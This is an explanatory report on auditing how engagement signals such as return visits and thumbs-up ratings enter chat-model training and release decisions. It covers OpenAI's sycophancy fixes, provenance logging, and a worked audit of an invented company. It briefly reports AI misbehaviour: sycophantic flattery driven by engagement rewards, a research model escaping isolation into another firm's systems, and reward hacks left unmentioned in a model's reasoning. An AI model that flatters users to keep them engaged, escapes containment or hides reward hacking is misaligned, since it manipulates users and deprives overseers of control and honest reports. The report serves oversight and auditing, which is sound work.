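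OpenAI has described changes to its use of feedback three times, each time without numbers. In its first explanation, it promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. By December, it had adjusted training so that user-feedback signals would not become too powerful, according to Low's copy of the Journal article. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable.

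These changes could reduce flattery, but their effect depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction. Meta's researchers used retention as their measure when they chose hearts as a training signal. If OpenAI did the same, the changes would give return visits a more direct role in training than they had in April. OpenAI could avoid this by using a follow-up survey or checking whether the user's problem stayed solved. An auditor would need the exact definition of the new measure to know which kind of change OpenAI had made.

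OpenAI's most specific promise, made in May 2025, was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgement. The Model Behavior team's concerns could have stopped HH under that rule. The best evidence that the rule works would be a version that OpenAI held back because of its personality even though test users liked it. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

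By November 2026 OpenAI had a more formal process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages: research in isolated computing environments, use by employees, and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI tightened the process after one of its research models broke out of isolation in July 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. It has also delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

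The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives more detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily staff can monitor it, partly by replaying records from its coding assistant. What employees then observe helps the company decide whether to release the model publicly. Before public release, it runs further tests, looks again at the alerts from internal use, and has outsiders test its most capable models. An internal Safety Advisory Group can check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. An auditor could therefore ask these bodies for minutes, whereas the public account of April 2025 doesn't name any bodies to ask.

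Both news reports describe reviews aimed at escape, misuse and models that act against their developers' intentions. Neither mentions A/B results, return rates or sycophancy. If several candidates pass such a review, the company can use a usage metric to choose among them. HH was among the highest scorers on safety evaluations, and its users' return visits later helped distinguish it from other candidates.

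## What must be documented and logged at each stage?

OpenAI's internal records could settle most of the open questions about the GPT-4o update. The table below lists the records that would let an auditor trace all four routes at any company, provided staff made them as they worked.

| Stage | Records to keep | Routes they document |
|---|---|---|
| Metric definition | Formula and code for each metric, with a version number, an owner and the dates it was in force | All four |
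| Logging | The query that drew conversations from the logs, the date it ran, which users it covered, and how many conversations it returned | Label, data selection |
| Choice of training data | Every filter and sampling rule, with the number of conversations before and after each | Data selection |
| Label construction | The rule and code that turned behaviour into labels, and the analysis behind the choice of signal | Label, settings |
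| Reward model | The exact version of its training data, and the saved model itself | Label |
| Training run | The configuration the program loaded, including every reward and its weight, and the reason for each change since the last run | Settings |
| Candidate checkpoints | Every candidate, including rejected ones, with its scores and the reason for rejecting it | Model selection |
| A/B test | The plan, the share of traffic and system prompt for each version, and the results for all versions | Settings, model selection |
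| Launch decision | The dashboard as it stood at the time, who approved the release, on what grounds, and who objected | Model selection |

Metric definitions need version numbers because a new formula can change which model wins. Suppose two candidate models each get 1,000 new users. Of model A's users, 400 come back on day 7 and 520 come back on day 7 or later. For model B, the figures are 390 and 560. If a dashboard's "day-7 retention" column counts only users who return on day 7, A ranks higher, but if it also counts those who return later, B does.

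How a company collects its logs also matters. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that changing a data-routing rule can alter the contents of a training set, even if the sources and the training code stay the same.

Counting conversations before and after each filter shows which filter removes the most. Suppose a query returns 2 million conversations, a safety filter removes 100,000, and a ten-turn minimum removes another 1.6 million. The minimum has removed 84% of the conversations that passed the safety filter, so an auditor would examine it first. The company would also have to count conversations by topic to notice a side effect such as Meta's surplus of romantic prompts.

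Staff should write the A/B plan before the test begins, naming the metrics, the length of the test and the result that would justify a launch. Otherwise they can pick whichever metric favours the version they already like. They should also save a copy of the dashboard as it appeared at the launch meeting, because the live numbers change as late data arrive, analysts correct formulas and users delete their accounts. An auditor who opens the live page a year later may see different numbers.

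Rejected candidate models are easy to overlook, but an auditor who has only the released model can't tell whether it was the most or least flattering of five candidates.

### An example record

W3C's PROV model has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a query or a saved model. An activity, such as a training run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes several ways to record these, including PROV-N, a notation for people to read, and PROV-JSON, a format for exchange between programs.

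Here is an invented record in slightly simplified PROV-N. It links a retention query to the reward-model dataset that the query helped to produce.

```
entity(return-query-v3, [sha256="9f2c...", label="1 if user returns within 7 days, else 0"])
entity(chat-logs-2026-09, [sha256="c07a..."])
entity(reward-data-v12, [sha256="41be...", rows=1000000])
activity(label-job-118, 2026-10-09T09:14:00, 2026-10-09T11:40:00)
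agent(analyst-27)

used(label-job-118, return-query-v3, -)
used(label-job-118, chat-logs-2026-09, -)
wasGeneratedBy(reward-data-v12, label-job-118, 2026-10-09T11:40:00)
wasAssociatedWith(label-job-118, analyst-27, -)
```

The first five lines name three entities, an activity and an agent, and the last four connect them. On 9 October, analyst 27 ran a job that used version 3 of the query and the September logs, and produced version 12 of the dataset. Someone can follow the links from the dataset back to the query and see that the labels record return visits.

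The record doesn't explain why the company chose return visits over, say, thumbs-up. Three more lines could connect the query to that decision:

```
activity(choose-signal-7, 2026-08-20T14:00:00, 2026-08-20T15:00:00)
used(choose-signal-7, signal-comparison-4, -)
wasGeneratedBy(return-query-v3, choose-signal-7, -)
```

Here "signal-comparison-4" is the analysis that staff looked at in the meeting, similar to Meta's regression of later activity on hearts. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that policy decisions, such as a safety threshold that candidates must meet, should be separate nodes in the lineage graph. A minimum retention level would be another such decision.

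### Trackers, registries and hashes

Companies already have tools that store much of the technical information. Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases keep each run's settings, dataset references and results. Model registries keep the versions of finished models and show which are ready for use. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS take fixed snapshots of datasets. Padovani and colleagues note that most machine-learning frameworks use their own formats for this information. This makes it hard to combine. They describe a program, MLflow2PROV, that converts MLflow's records into PROV graphs and adds the history of the code.

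Connecting these tools to the ones product analysts use is probably harder. The same model might be run 4471 in the tracker, version 8.2 in the registry and "variant B" in the A/B testing software. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a shared format in which every entry has fields for the same model, dataset and deployment identifiers.

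Companies often reduce a model's numerical precision before deployment to save memory. This slightly changes its behaviour but usually not its name, so even a consistent name may not identify the exact version. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore want companies to tag every response with the exact checkpoint, prompt and settings that produced it. An auditor could use these tags to tell whether a ChatGPT conversation from 28 April 2025 came from HH or GG.

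A content hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. If the training record includes the hash of the reward-model dataset, the company can later show that the file it gives an auditor is the one it trained on. Hashes can also protect the log if each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, because the hashes will no longer match if anyone edits, deletes or reorders old entries. According to *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), neither PROV nor MLflow has this protection as a main design goal.

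Nakrani tampered with the records of a small logging library of this kind 2,000 times, in four ways, and the library detected every change. But someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every hash after it. To prevent this, a company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service.

A signed attestation also identifies who is responsible for a claim. A person or system signs a statement such as "this checkpoint came from this dataset and this configuration", and the statement includes the checkpoint's hash so that nobody can attach it to a different model. The statement could still be false. Nakrani's design assumes that people record events honestly, and if someone records a false reason for a launch, a chain of hashes will preserve it.

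### Two proposals from 2026

Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was live, what instructions it had and who approved it. In many companies, that information is scattered across trackers, configuration files and email threads. The researchers propose a single log that covers decisions as well as training runs.

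The log has three types of decision: approvals, waivers and attestations. A waiver is a limited or temporary exception to one of the company's controls. Each entry gives the person responsible, their reasons, the models or datasets concerned, any conditions, and links to documents such as test reports. The rules can require an approval before any deployment. OpenAI has said since May 2025 that a tester's judgement can be enough to block a launch, so overruling a tester would be a natural case for a waiver.

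Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, have a different aim, which is to keep malicious or altered models out of a company's systems. They list six signed claims about training:

- the datasets, their versions and the sampling policies
- the code and configuration
- the software environment
- a summary of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate
- the hardware
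- the times, logs and output files of the run.

Six more claims concern the release: the model's identity, its file format, any code embedded in it, security scans, an evaluation summary, and the permissions it needs. An automatic gate checks the evidence, then admits the model, quarantines it or blocks it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper, so it has no results on how well the gate works.

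A company could satisfy all twelve claims and still choose its releases by retention. Tan and colleagues also store parts of the hyperparameter summary as hashes, so an auditor could use them to check a settings file but not to learn what the settings were. The claims use in-toto, a framework for signed statements about how software was built. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto can't properly represent a model with several parents, a training step with unpredictable results, or a policy decision.

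The table compares the two proposals with a plain list of datasets, which is the simplest record a company might keep.

| Route | List of datasets | Tan and colleagues' claims | Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Names the reward model's dataset, but not the rule behind its labels | Catches the dataset and the labelling code, if the reward model has its own claims | Catches the feedback process, the dataset, the reward model and the runs that used it |
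| Data selection | Misses the filter | Catches the sampling rule, but not the reason for it | Catches a summary of the processing, and who approved the dataset and why |
| Settings | Misses it | Catches a new reward weight in the configuration, but not the metric behind it | Catches the new weight, and the reason only if staff log the change as a decision |
| Model selection | Misses it | Misses it, because the claims describe one model and not the choice between several | Catches the approval and its stated reasons, but has no entry type for rejecting a candidate |

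The audit trail covers the most, but its value depends on what people write in the "reasons" field. An entry like "Good online results" would satisfy the format without showing whether users came back more often or just pressed thumbs-up. A company could require staff to list the candidates they compared, the metric they used to choose between them and any objections. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a log gives the order of events without proving that one caused another. If a manager opened a retention chart on Monday and approved the release on Tuesday, the chart may or may not have been the reason.

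### Why the records can't wait

Cesarano and Monperrus explain that an auditor can't check how a model was trained by repeating the training and comparing the weights, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. With ordinary software, an auditor can often make this kind of check by rebuilding the program from the same source code and comparing the two files.

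One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Training splits sums across many processors, which may finish in a different order each time, and the small differences build up over millions of steps.

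An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights can't conclude anything from the mismatch. The log from the original run is the only authoritative record of how the company trained the model, and the company can't recreate it later. Earlier steps, such as filtering and labelling, are easier to check because they usually give the same output from the same input. If the company has kept the query and the logs, an auditor can rerun the labelling job and expect an identical file.

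The log also has to come from the run itself, not the plan for it. In a small Google run where training acted directly on the model's written reasoning, the share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If an engineer switched on a setting like that by mistake, an auditor relying on the design document would miss it, but the configuration the program loaded should show it.

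### What would it cost?

Logging takes little computing time. Nakrani's library took about 22 microseconds to record each event in a test with 10,000 events, and 39 microseconds in a test with 100,000. At those speeds, logging all 400 million daily requests to Cursor's Tab feature would take one processor core about 2.4 to 4.3 hours a day. The records in the first table need far fewer entries, because most of them cover runs and decisions rather than individual messages.

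Saved models take up more space. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes. Forty candidates, roughly the number a company would need to detect a modest link between flattery and retention, would fill 5.6 terabytes, which is little for a company that trains such models. Keeping only the hashes would take almost no space, but nobody could then test the rejected candidates for flattery.

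Engineering time is harder to estimate. Ojewale and colleagues added logging to a training script with a few lines of code, but they did so in a small demonstration, not at a company with dozens of teams and several generations of software. Padovani and colleagues say that developers neglect provenance tracking because it takes work, can slow training and often brings no immediate benefit. Legal risk may also discourage documentation. Cesarano and Monperrus note that disclosing a model's lineage can expose a company to more liability, and a frank account of why it released a model could become evidence against it.

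The most difficult conflict is with users' privacy. An auditor checking a reward model's labels would like to see the original conversations, but these may include health worries and family quarrels, and users may ask the company to delete them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal text as possible in the main log and linking to fuller records with stricter access controls.

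An auditor can do many checks without the text of the conversations. Chai's labels depend only on how many messages the user sent afterwards, and Meta's depend only on whether a response got a heart, so an auditor could recompute both from message numbers and reactions. To check Meta's breadth metric, an auditor would need only the number of people in each test group who were active on no days, one day, two days and so on. The text matters more for finding out what a reward model has learned, such as whether it gives higher scores to responses that say goodbye. Even then, a company that has deleted the conversations can run the saved reward model on newly written ones.

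Deleting even one conversation also changes the hash of the whole file, so it no longer matches the original. A company can avoid this by hashing each conversation separately and then hashing the list of hashes. An auditor can then still verify the remaining conversations and see exactly where one is missing.

Hashes of short messages aren't anonymous, however, because anyone can hash a guess such as "thanks, bye" and look for a match. The company can add a secret random value to each message before hashing it and delete that value when it deletes the message.

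### What do model cards disclose about user signals?

Model cards and system cards are public documents that describe a model when a company releases it. Ojewale and colleagues call these snapshots, which staff often compile by hand from internal notes and dashboards. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from 2025, lists "human preference" data among the material for post-training. This could mean rankings by paid annotators, users' choices between two answers, or both. An auditor would need to know which, because only users' choices would bring users' reactions into the model's training.

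Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer, but its contents page shows about one page on model training. The assessments of frontier risks, including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, run from page 13 to past page 90. One page is enough to name the user signals that went into a model, but not to document how the company turned them into labels or whether they influenced its choice of checkpoint.

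Companies have given more detailed accounts in other kinds of document. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a blog post describing its reward signal based on thumbs ratings. Meta published its engagement results in a research paper.

Outside scoring may encourage companies to make more specific disclosures. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models awards points for individual disclosures. Google earned a point for naming its web crawlers and explaining how websites can opt out. An equally specific disclosure about user signals would name each signal, state whether it affected training or the choice of release, and define any retention metric used.

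A company that considers those details secret could still publish a signed hash of its launch record on the day of release. Ojewale and colleagues suggest something similar for companies that need to rely on each other's records without seeing them. Outsiders would learn nothing from the hash at first, but an auditor who later obtained the record could use the hash to check that nobody had changed the record since the launch.

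## How would an auditor trace a metric, step by step?

An auditor can trace a product metric forward from the metric to everything that uses it, and backward from the released weights to everything that shaped them. If the company's records are good enough, both searches find the same path between the metric and the weights.

### Precedents from other kinds of audit

No published audit of a chat model appears to have carried out the whole procedure. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than ordinary users, and they focused much more on what models can do than on how companies make decisions. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an audit of AI companions that used internal records, but these covered the running product rather than training.

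The individual steps have a longer history. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides a company's audit of its own system into five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. It illustrates them with an invented consulting firm that is building a child-abuse screening tool and a smile detector for photo booths. Financial auditors also have ways to follow a transaction through a company and to check whether its books leave anything out.

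The closest precedent for tracing engagement comes from the social network X, which has published much of the code that chooses posts for its users. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where the running system depended on something X had not released. One was the set of 30 weights that combine predictions of engagement, such as likes, replies and reposts, into a single score. The published default for every weight is zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could identify kinds of engagement that X predicts but not which ones it rewards. An auditor inside a company could ask for the missing weights.

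The worked example below uses an invented company, Larkmoor, and invented figures. Larkmoor has a chat assistant called Lark and released Lark 5 on 15 September.

### Step 1: Fix the question and list the metrics

The auditor asks whether any number that Larkmoor computes from users' behaviour affected the weights of Lark 5, or the decision to release it, between 1 March and 15 September. "Does Larkmoor optimise for engagement?" would be too vague to audit, and staff may not think of satisfaction signals such as a thumbs-up as engagement.

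An auditor can't tell from Larkmoor's catalogue of 14 metrics whether any are missing. *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, deals with the same problem in accounting. Examining a company's recorded debts won't reveal the unrecorded ones, so the auditor should start from something that would include them, such as later payments to suppliers.

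Here the auditor starts from the queries that fill Larkmoor's internal dashboards and finds three more metrics. One is the follow-on rate. Lark sometimes asks a user which of two answers is better, and the follow-on rate is the share of users who send another message after choosing. The list now has 17 metrics, each with its formula.

### Step 2: Trace forward from each metric

For each metric, the auditor finds the query that computes it, the tables that the query uses or fills, and every program or person that reads those tables. Larkmoor's database logs who read what. The auditor follows each trail until it reaches training, a launch decision, or something unrelated to the model, such as the advertising budget.

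Thirteen of the 17 metrics go only to billing, marketing and capacity planning. The trails from the other four lead towards the model.

| Metric | What reads it or its underlying data |
|---|---|
| Day-7 return rate | The launch dashboard, and an analyst's notebook from May |
| Thumbs-up rate | The launch dashboard |
| Users' choices between two answers | The job that builds the reward model's dataset |
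| Follow-on rate | The same job |

The notebook is a file in which an analyst ran calculations and drew charts. No program reads its output, so automated tracing ends there, but a person may have acted on the results.

### Step 3: Trace backward from the released weights

The auditor computes the hash of the model file serving users and looks it up in Larkmoor's model registry. The hash matches candidate F, one of eight finalists. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends checking that the version in production is the one that went through safety evaluation. The paper also suggests tracing a worrying output back through the training data. In a chat model, this rarely leads to a single example because every reply depends on a very large number of weights, so it is easier to start from the file.

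Candidate F came from a reinforcement learning run with three reward signals: helpfulness (weighted 0.6), safety (0.2), and warmth (0.2). The helpfulness scores came from a reward model called R9, which Larkmoor had trained on 400,000 comparisons between two answers, 340,000 labelled by paid annotators and 60,000 by users. The configuration file's history shows that an engineer raised the weight on warmth from 0.1 to 0.2 on 4 June, with the comment "per analysis".

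The code also contains a reward for long sessions, with a weight of 0.3. Engineers had used it for Lark 3 and never deleted it, but no run that contributed to Lark 5 loaded it. An auditor who read only the code could mistake it for the audit's most important finding. Bekavac and Mayer had the same problem at X, where old code that the current product never reaches still refers to 36 settings that the release no longer defines. If they hadn't checked whether the live system could reach that code, they would have reported those settings as missing evidence.

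Sometimes an auditor can't trace a metric past an outside supplier. One supplier sold Larkmoor 40,000 of the annotators' comparisons and won't say where the prompts came from. Bekavac and Mayer grade each component by how much of it they can inspect: the logic and its settings, the logic alone, only the point where the system calls it, or only its name. A similar scale would let Larkmoor's auditor record that they can inspect the supplier's labels but not the origin of the prompts.

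### Step 4: Reconcile the two graphs

The forward and backward graphs both show that users' choices went into R9, and that candidate F appeared on a dashboard with its return and thumbs-up rates. Three findings remain unresolved. The job that builds R9's dataset reads follow-on messages, although its documentation doesn't mention them. The analyst's notebook used return rates in May, but nothing later appears to have used the results. In June, an engineer doubled the weight on warmth because of an analysis that the training records don't identify.

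The auditor investigates the first of these by borrowing the walkthrough from financial auditing. PCAOB's *AS 2201* describes a walkthrough as following one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and questioning the staff at each important point. Larkmoor's auditor follows one comparison instead. On 12 April, a user asked about a dispute with a landlord, chose the second of two answers and closed the app. The choice is in the logs but not in R9's dataset.

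The engineer responsible explains that the job discards choices by people who send nothing afterwards, because they may have clicked at random to dismiss the question. That worry is reasonable, but people also leave because they have got what they needed, and R9 was not trained on their choices. The filter removed 22,000 of 82,000 choices, leaving the 60,000 in the dataset. Users' decisions to keep talking had therefore shaped the training data, and nobody had documented this.

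The auditor then asks the analyst an open question about what happened to the results in the notebook. A leading question, such as whether the team had raised warmth to improve retention, might have led someone who only half remembered to say yes. The analyst says that the notebook compared variants of Lark 4, that the warmer ones had better day-7 return, and that the training team received the chart. The auditor finds the message, dated 2 June, and the engineer who changed the weight two days later confirms that this was the analysis mentioned in the comment.

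The PCAOB ranks tests of a company's controls by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, the tests are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the procedure. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. If the auditor had not found the message, only two people's memories would have supported the link from return rates to warmth, and the final report should have graded that link as weakly supported.

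When documents are missing, Raji and colleagues would let auditors write them or require the product team to do so. That may be useful for describing how a system works, but it is risky for reconstructing a decision, because a note the engineer writes in October about why the weight changed in June is only a recollection.

### Step 5: Test whether the records are complete

Both graphs depend on Larkmoor's registry of training runs. If someone trained a model and never registered it, both searches may miss it. Nakrani's chain of hashes would not help, because it can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

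The auditor therefore needs a list that somebody else keeps for a different purpose. Larkmoor's compute scheduler, which assigns machines to jobs, keeps a log that the finance team uses to charge departments for machine time. The log lists 840 training jobs during the audit period. The auditor checks the registry for the 40 largest jobs, following the PCAOB's advice to examine individually any items too important to leave to sampling. The auditor then picks 60 of the other 800 at random and finds that all 100 jobs are in the registry.

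Suppose that 5% of those jobs were actually missing from the registry. Each random pick would then have a 95% chance of being registered, and the chance that all 60 were registered would be about

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A registry with gaps that large would pass the test less than one time in twenty. The auditor can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the missing share is under 5%. The rule of three gives the same answer without a calculator: if a random sample of n items has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. It comes from finding the rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

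(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A clean sample of 60 gives a limit of 5%, and a clean sample of 300 gives 1%.

In the PCAOB's example, which uses the same figures, an auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5%, so no failures in 60 items may be good enough, but two or more are not. The PCAOB also says that auditors should ordinarily count an item they can't check as a failure. If the scheduler's details for one of Larkmoor's 60 jobs had expired, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 7.7%.

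Even if the sample is clean, 5% of the 800 jobs, or 40, could still be unregistered. If Larkmoor had hidden just one job, the sample had only a 7.5% chance of including it. Random sampling is therefore a good test of whether staff usually register their runs, but it is unlikely to find a run that somebody wanted to conceal. To look for concealed runs, the auditor returns to the database log, lists the 19 jobs that read data behind any of the four metrics, and checks every one.

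The scheduler also covers only Larkmoor's own machines, so the auditor compares the registry with bills from cloud providers. Decisions need a different source because they don't use machine time. The servers' log shows that Larkmoor changed the live model 11 times in the period, which is few enough for the auditor to look for an approval for each change.

Looking up registered runs in the scheduler's log tests whether those runs took place. Financial auditors call this a test of existence and distinguish it from a test of completeness, which here means checking that every run that took place was registered. A company could pass either test and fail the other.

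### Step 6: Remove the metric and see what changes

The graph shows where a metric could have had an effect. To find out whether it did, the auditor removes the metric and repeats the decision or the training. Bekavac and Mayer suggest a similar experiment for X, comparing the scores of matched posts with the author's verified status switched on and off. They could not run it because X has not released the ranking model.

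#### Re-ranking the candidates

Larkmoor's launch dashboard gives each candidate up to ten points for helpfulness, as judged by annotators, and up to ten each for thumbs-up and day-7 return in an A/B test. It then computes

launch score = 0.5 × helpfulness + 0.2 × thumbs-up + 0.3 × return

All eight candidates had passed the safety tests, and the minutes of the launch meeting show that staff released the one with the highest score.

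| Candidate | Helpfulness | Thumbs-up | Return | Launch score | Score without return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.20 | 4.00 |
| B | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.40 | 4.50 |
| C | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.40 | **5.20** |
| D | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.70 | 3.90 |
| E | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.30 | 3.80 |
| F | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | **7.50** | 5.10 |
| G | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.45 | 4.95 |
| H | 5.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.20 | 4.10 |

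Without the return column, C wins instead of F. But C's lead is only 0.1, and other test users or annotators would have produced slightly different scores. Each return point stands for 0.2 percentage points of retention. With 50,000 users per candidate, chance typically moves a candidate's return score by about one point.

To allow for this, the auditor redraws the test users and the annotators' judgements at random 1,000 times, letting the same person or judgement appear more than once, and recalculates the scores each time. With the return column, F wins about 930 times. Without it, F wins about 330 times and C about 530. The return rate turned a close contest into a fairly safe win for F, so saying that it "changed the winner" is a little too strong.

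The thumbs-up column complicates this, because candidates with high return rates also tended to get more thumbs-up (the correlation across the eight is 0.81). When two signals favour the same candidates, removing one may change little because the other still favours them. If the auditor removes thumbs-up and keeps return, F still wins. If the auditor removes both, C leads on helpfulness alone and F falls to joint third. The auditor should therefore remove each signal separately and both together, because removing thumbs-up alone might suggest that it didn't matter.

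The calculation also takes the eight candidates as given, although Larkmoor's engineers might have built different ones if they had never measured return. If the staff at the launch meeting had decided by discussion instead of following the formula, the auditor would know only which candidate the formula would have selected.

#### Retraining the reward model

To trace the effect of the users' choices, the auditor asks Larkmoor to retrain R9 without the 60,000 comparisons that users labelled. The auditor then takes 1,000 test comparisons chosen before the retraining, each with one prompt and two answers, and counts how many flip, meaning that the retrained model gives the higher score to the answer R9 had scored lower.

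A raw count would be misleading because even two reward models trained on identical data occasionally disagree, since training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. Removing 15% of the data may also make the model slightly worse, regardless of who labelled it. Larkmoor therefore retrains R9 in four ways, five times each.

| Training data | Average flips per 1,000 |
|---|---|
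| All 400,000 comparisons, with a new random start | 52 |
| Without 60,000 annotator-labelled comparisons, chosen at random | 60 |
| Without the 60,000 user-labelled comparisons | 84 |
| All 400,000, plus the 22,000 choices that the filter had discarded | 55 |

Removing the users' comparisons produces 24 more flips than removing the same number of annotators' comparisons. If results within each group vary by only a few flips, that difference is unlikely to be chance. But it could come from the users' tastes or from their prompts, which cover different topics from the ones the annotators saw. Larkmoor could separate the two by having annotators label the users' 60,000 comparisons and retraining R9 on their answers.

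The auditor also asks people who don't know which model scored which answer higher to read the flips. In one typical run without the users' comparisons, 57 of 84 flips went from a warmer answer to a plainer one. In the run without random annotators' comparisons, 30 of 60 did. The users' choices had apparently made R9 score warmer answers somewhat higher.

A small number of flips would not have shown that users' choices were harmless. If annotators like flattery as much as users do, R9 would learn to reward it from either group, and removing one group's labels would change little. Raji and colleagues repeat an older warning that machine-learning systems mix their sources so thoroughly that changing anything changes everything, which makes it practically impossible to isolate the effect of one improvement. The test measures only what users' labels added to the rest of the training data, not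 what they would have done alone or what earlier users had contributed through previous versions of Lark, which may have written many of the answers that annotators compared.

Restoring the discarded choices makes no difference that the auditor can distinguish from chance. If the 1,000 test comparisons include few short practical questions, the filter may still matter for those questions, where people often leave as soon as they have an answer.

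A count of flips also doesn't measure how much Lark 5 itself changed, because reinforcement learning can magnify a small bias in the reward, as it did with the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot. To measure the effect on Lark, Larkmoor would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with the retrained reward model, preferably several times. Measuring the effect of the extra weight on warmth would also require repeated training. If each repetition would take three weeks of machine time and Larkmoor refuses, the auditor should report the effect of the weight as unmeasured, not as zero.

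### Step 7: Report each arrow

The auditor reports every link separately, since strong evidence for one says little about the next.

| Arrow | Route | Evidence | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices to R9 | Label | Auditor reran the labelling job and got an identical file | 24 more flips per 1,000 than in the control |
| Follow-on messages to R9's dataset | Data selection | Auditor reran the filter | None distinguishable from chance |
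| Day-7 return to the weight on warmth | Settings | A dated message and two interviews | Not measured |
| Day-7 return to the release of F | Model selection | Auditor recalculated the scores from the saved dashboard | F wins about 93% of redraws with it and 33% without |
| Thumbs-up to the release of F | Model selection | Same as above | F still wins without it, but falls to joint third without both thumbs-up and return |

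The evidence and the effect need separate columns because a company can thoroughly document a link that made no difference, as with the follow-on filter. The weight on warmth may have changed Lark 5 more than anything else in the table, but the auditor has no measurement of it.

The report should also list each arrow the auditor rejected, such as the old reward for long sessions, with the reason for rejecting it. Otherwise the next person to search the code will find that reward and suspect a cover-up. The report should list the origin of the supplier's 40,000 comparisons as unresolved.

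Problems that Larkmoor can fix need a more practical format. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding about a company that deletes conversations before anyone can investigate an incident. The finding includes a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response and a named owner. An auditor could report Larkmoor's undocumented filter the same way, naming the data team as owner and recommending that the team document the rule and count what it removes.

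None of this would show Larkmoor whether people are better off with candidate F than with C. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a similar limit of audits of recommendation code, which can find flaws in how a system processes data but can't by themselves assess risks that depend on how people use the platform.

The auditor's overall conclusion also depends on what Larkmoor was willing to show. When a company restricts an auditor's work in an audit of financial controls, the PCAOB requires the auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion. If Larkmoor had withheld the scheduler's log, a lineage auditor could still have reported the five arrows, but could not have concluded that the search was likely to have found the others.

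## Where does the trail break, and what can tests of the model recover?

Larkmoor's auditor could link return rates to the weight on warmth because someone had kept a message from 2 June. Often no such message exists, and a metric can keep influencing a model after every record of it has disappeared. Tests of the finished model can recover some of the missing information.

### Text written by an earlier model

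Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the responses of another, the teacher. Companies also have older models write example conversations, known as synthetic data. Either way, the student's training file contains prompts and responses but no clicks, ratings or return visits.

Suppose a company trained Model 1 to keep users talking, and 30% of its replies now end with an offer of more help. The company deletes the usage logs, has Model 1 write 500,000 answers, and trains Model 2 from scratch on them. About 150,000 of the answers end with an offer, so Model 2 learns to make offers at roughly the same rate. An auditor could trace Model 2's data to Model 1 but no further, because the usage logs are gone. If another company owned Model 1, the auditor might not be able to trace the data even to Model 1.

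A habit can spread through text alone. A new version of Meta's characters copied emojis from old conversations even though its reward model couldn't detect them. A company can filter synthetic answers only for habits it knows about.

### Rewritten instructions for annotators and AI judges

Paid annotators work from written guidelines, and a language model acting as a judge works from a similar document called a rubric. Suppose usage results show that people return more often after warm replies, and staff add a line telling annotators to prefer the response that shows more interest in the user. The annotators' choices change, but the dataset still looks like a set of independent human judgements. Meta's revision of its guidelines after version 12 is a real example.

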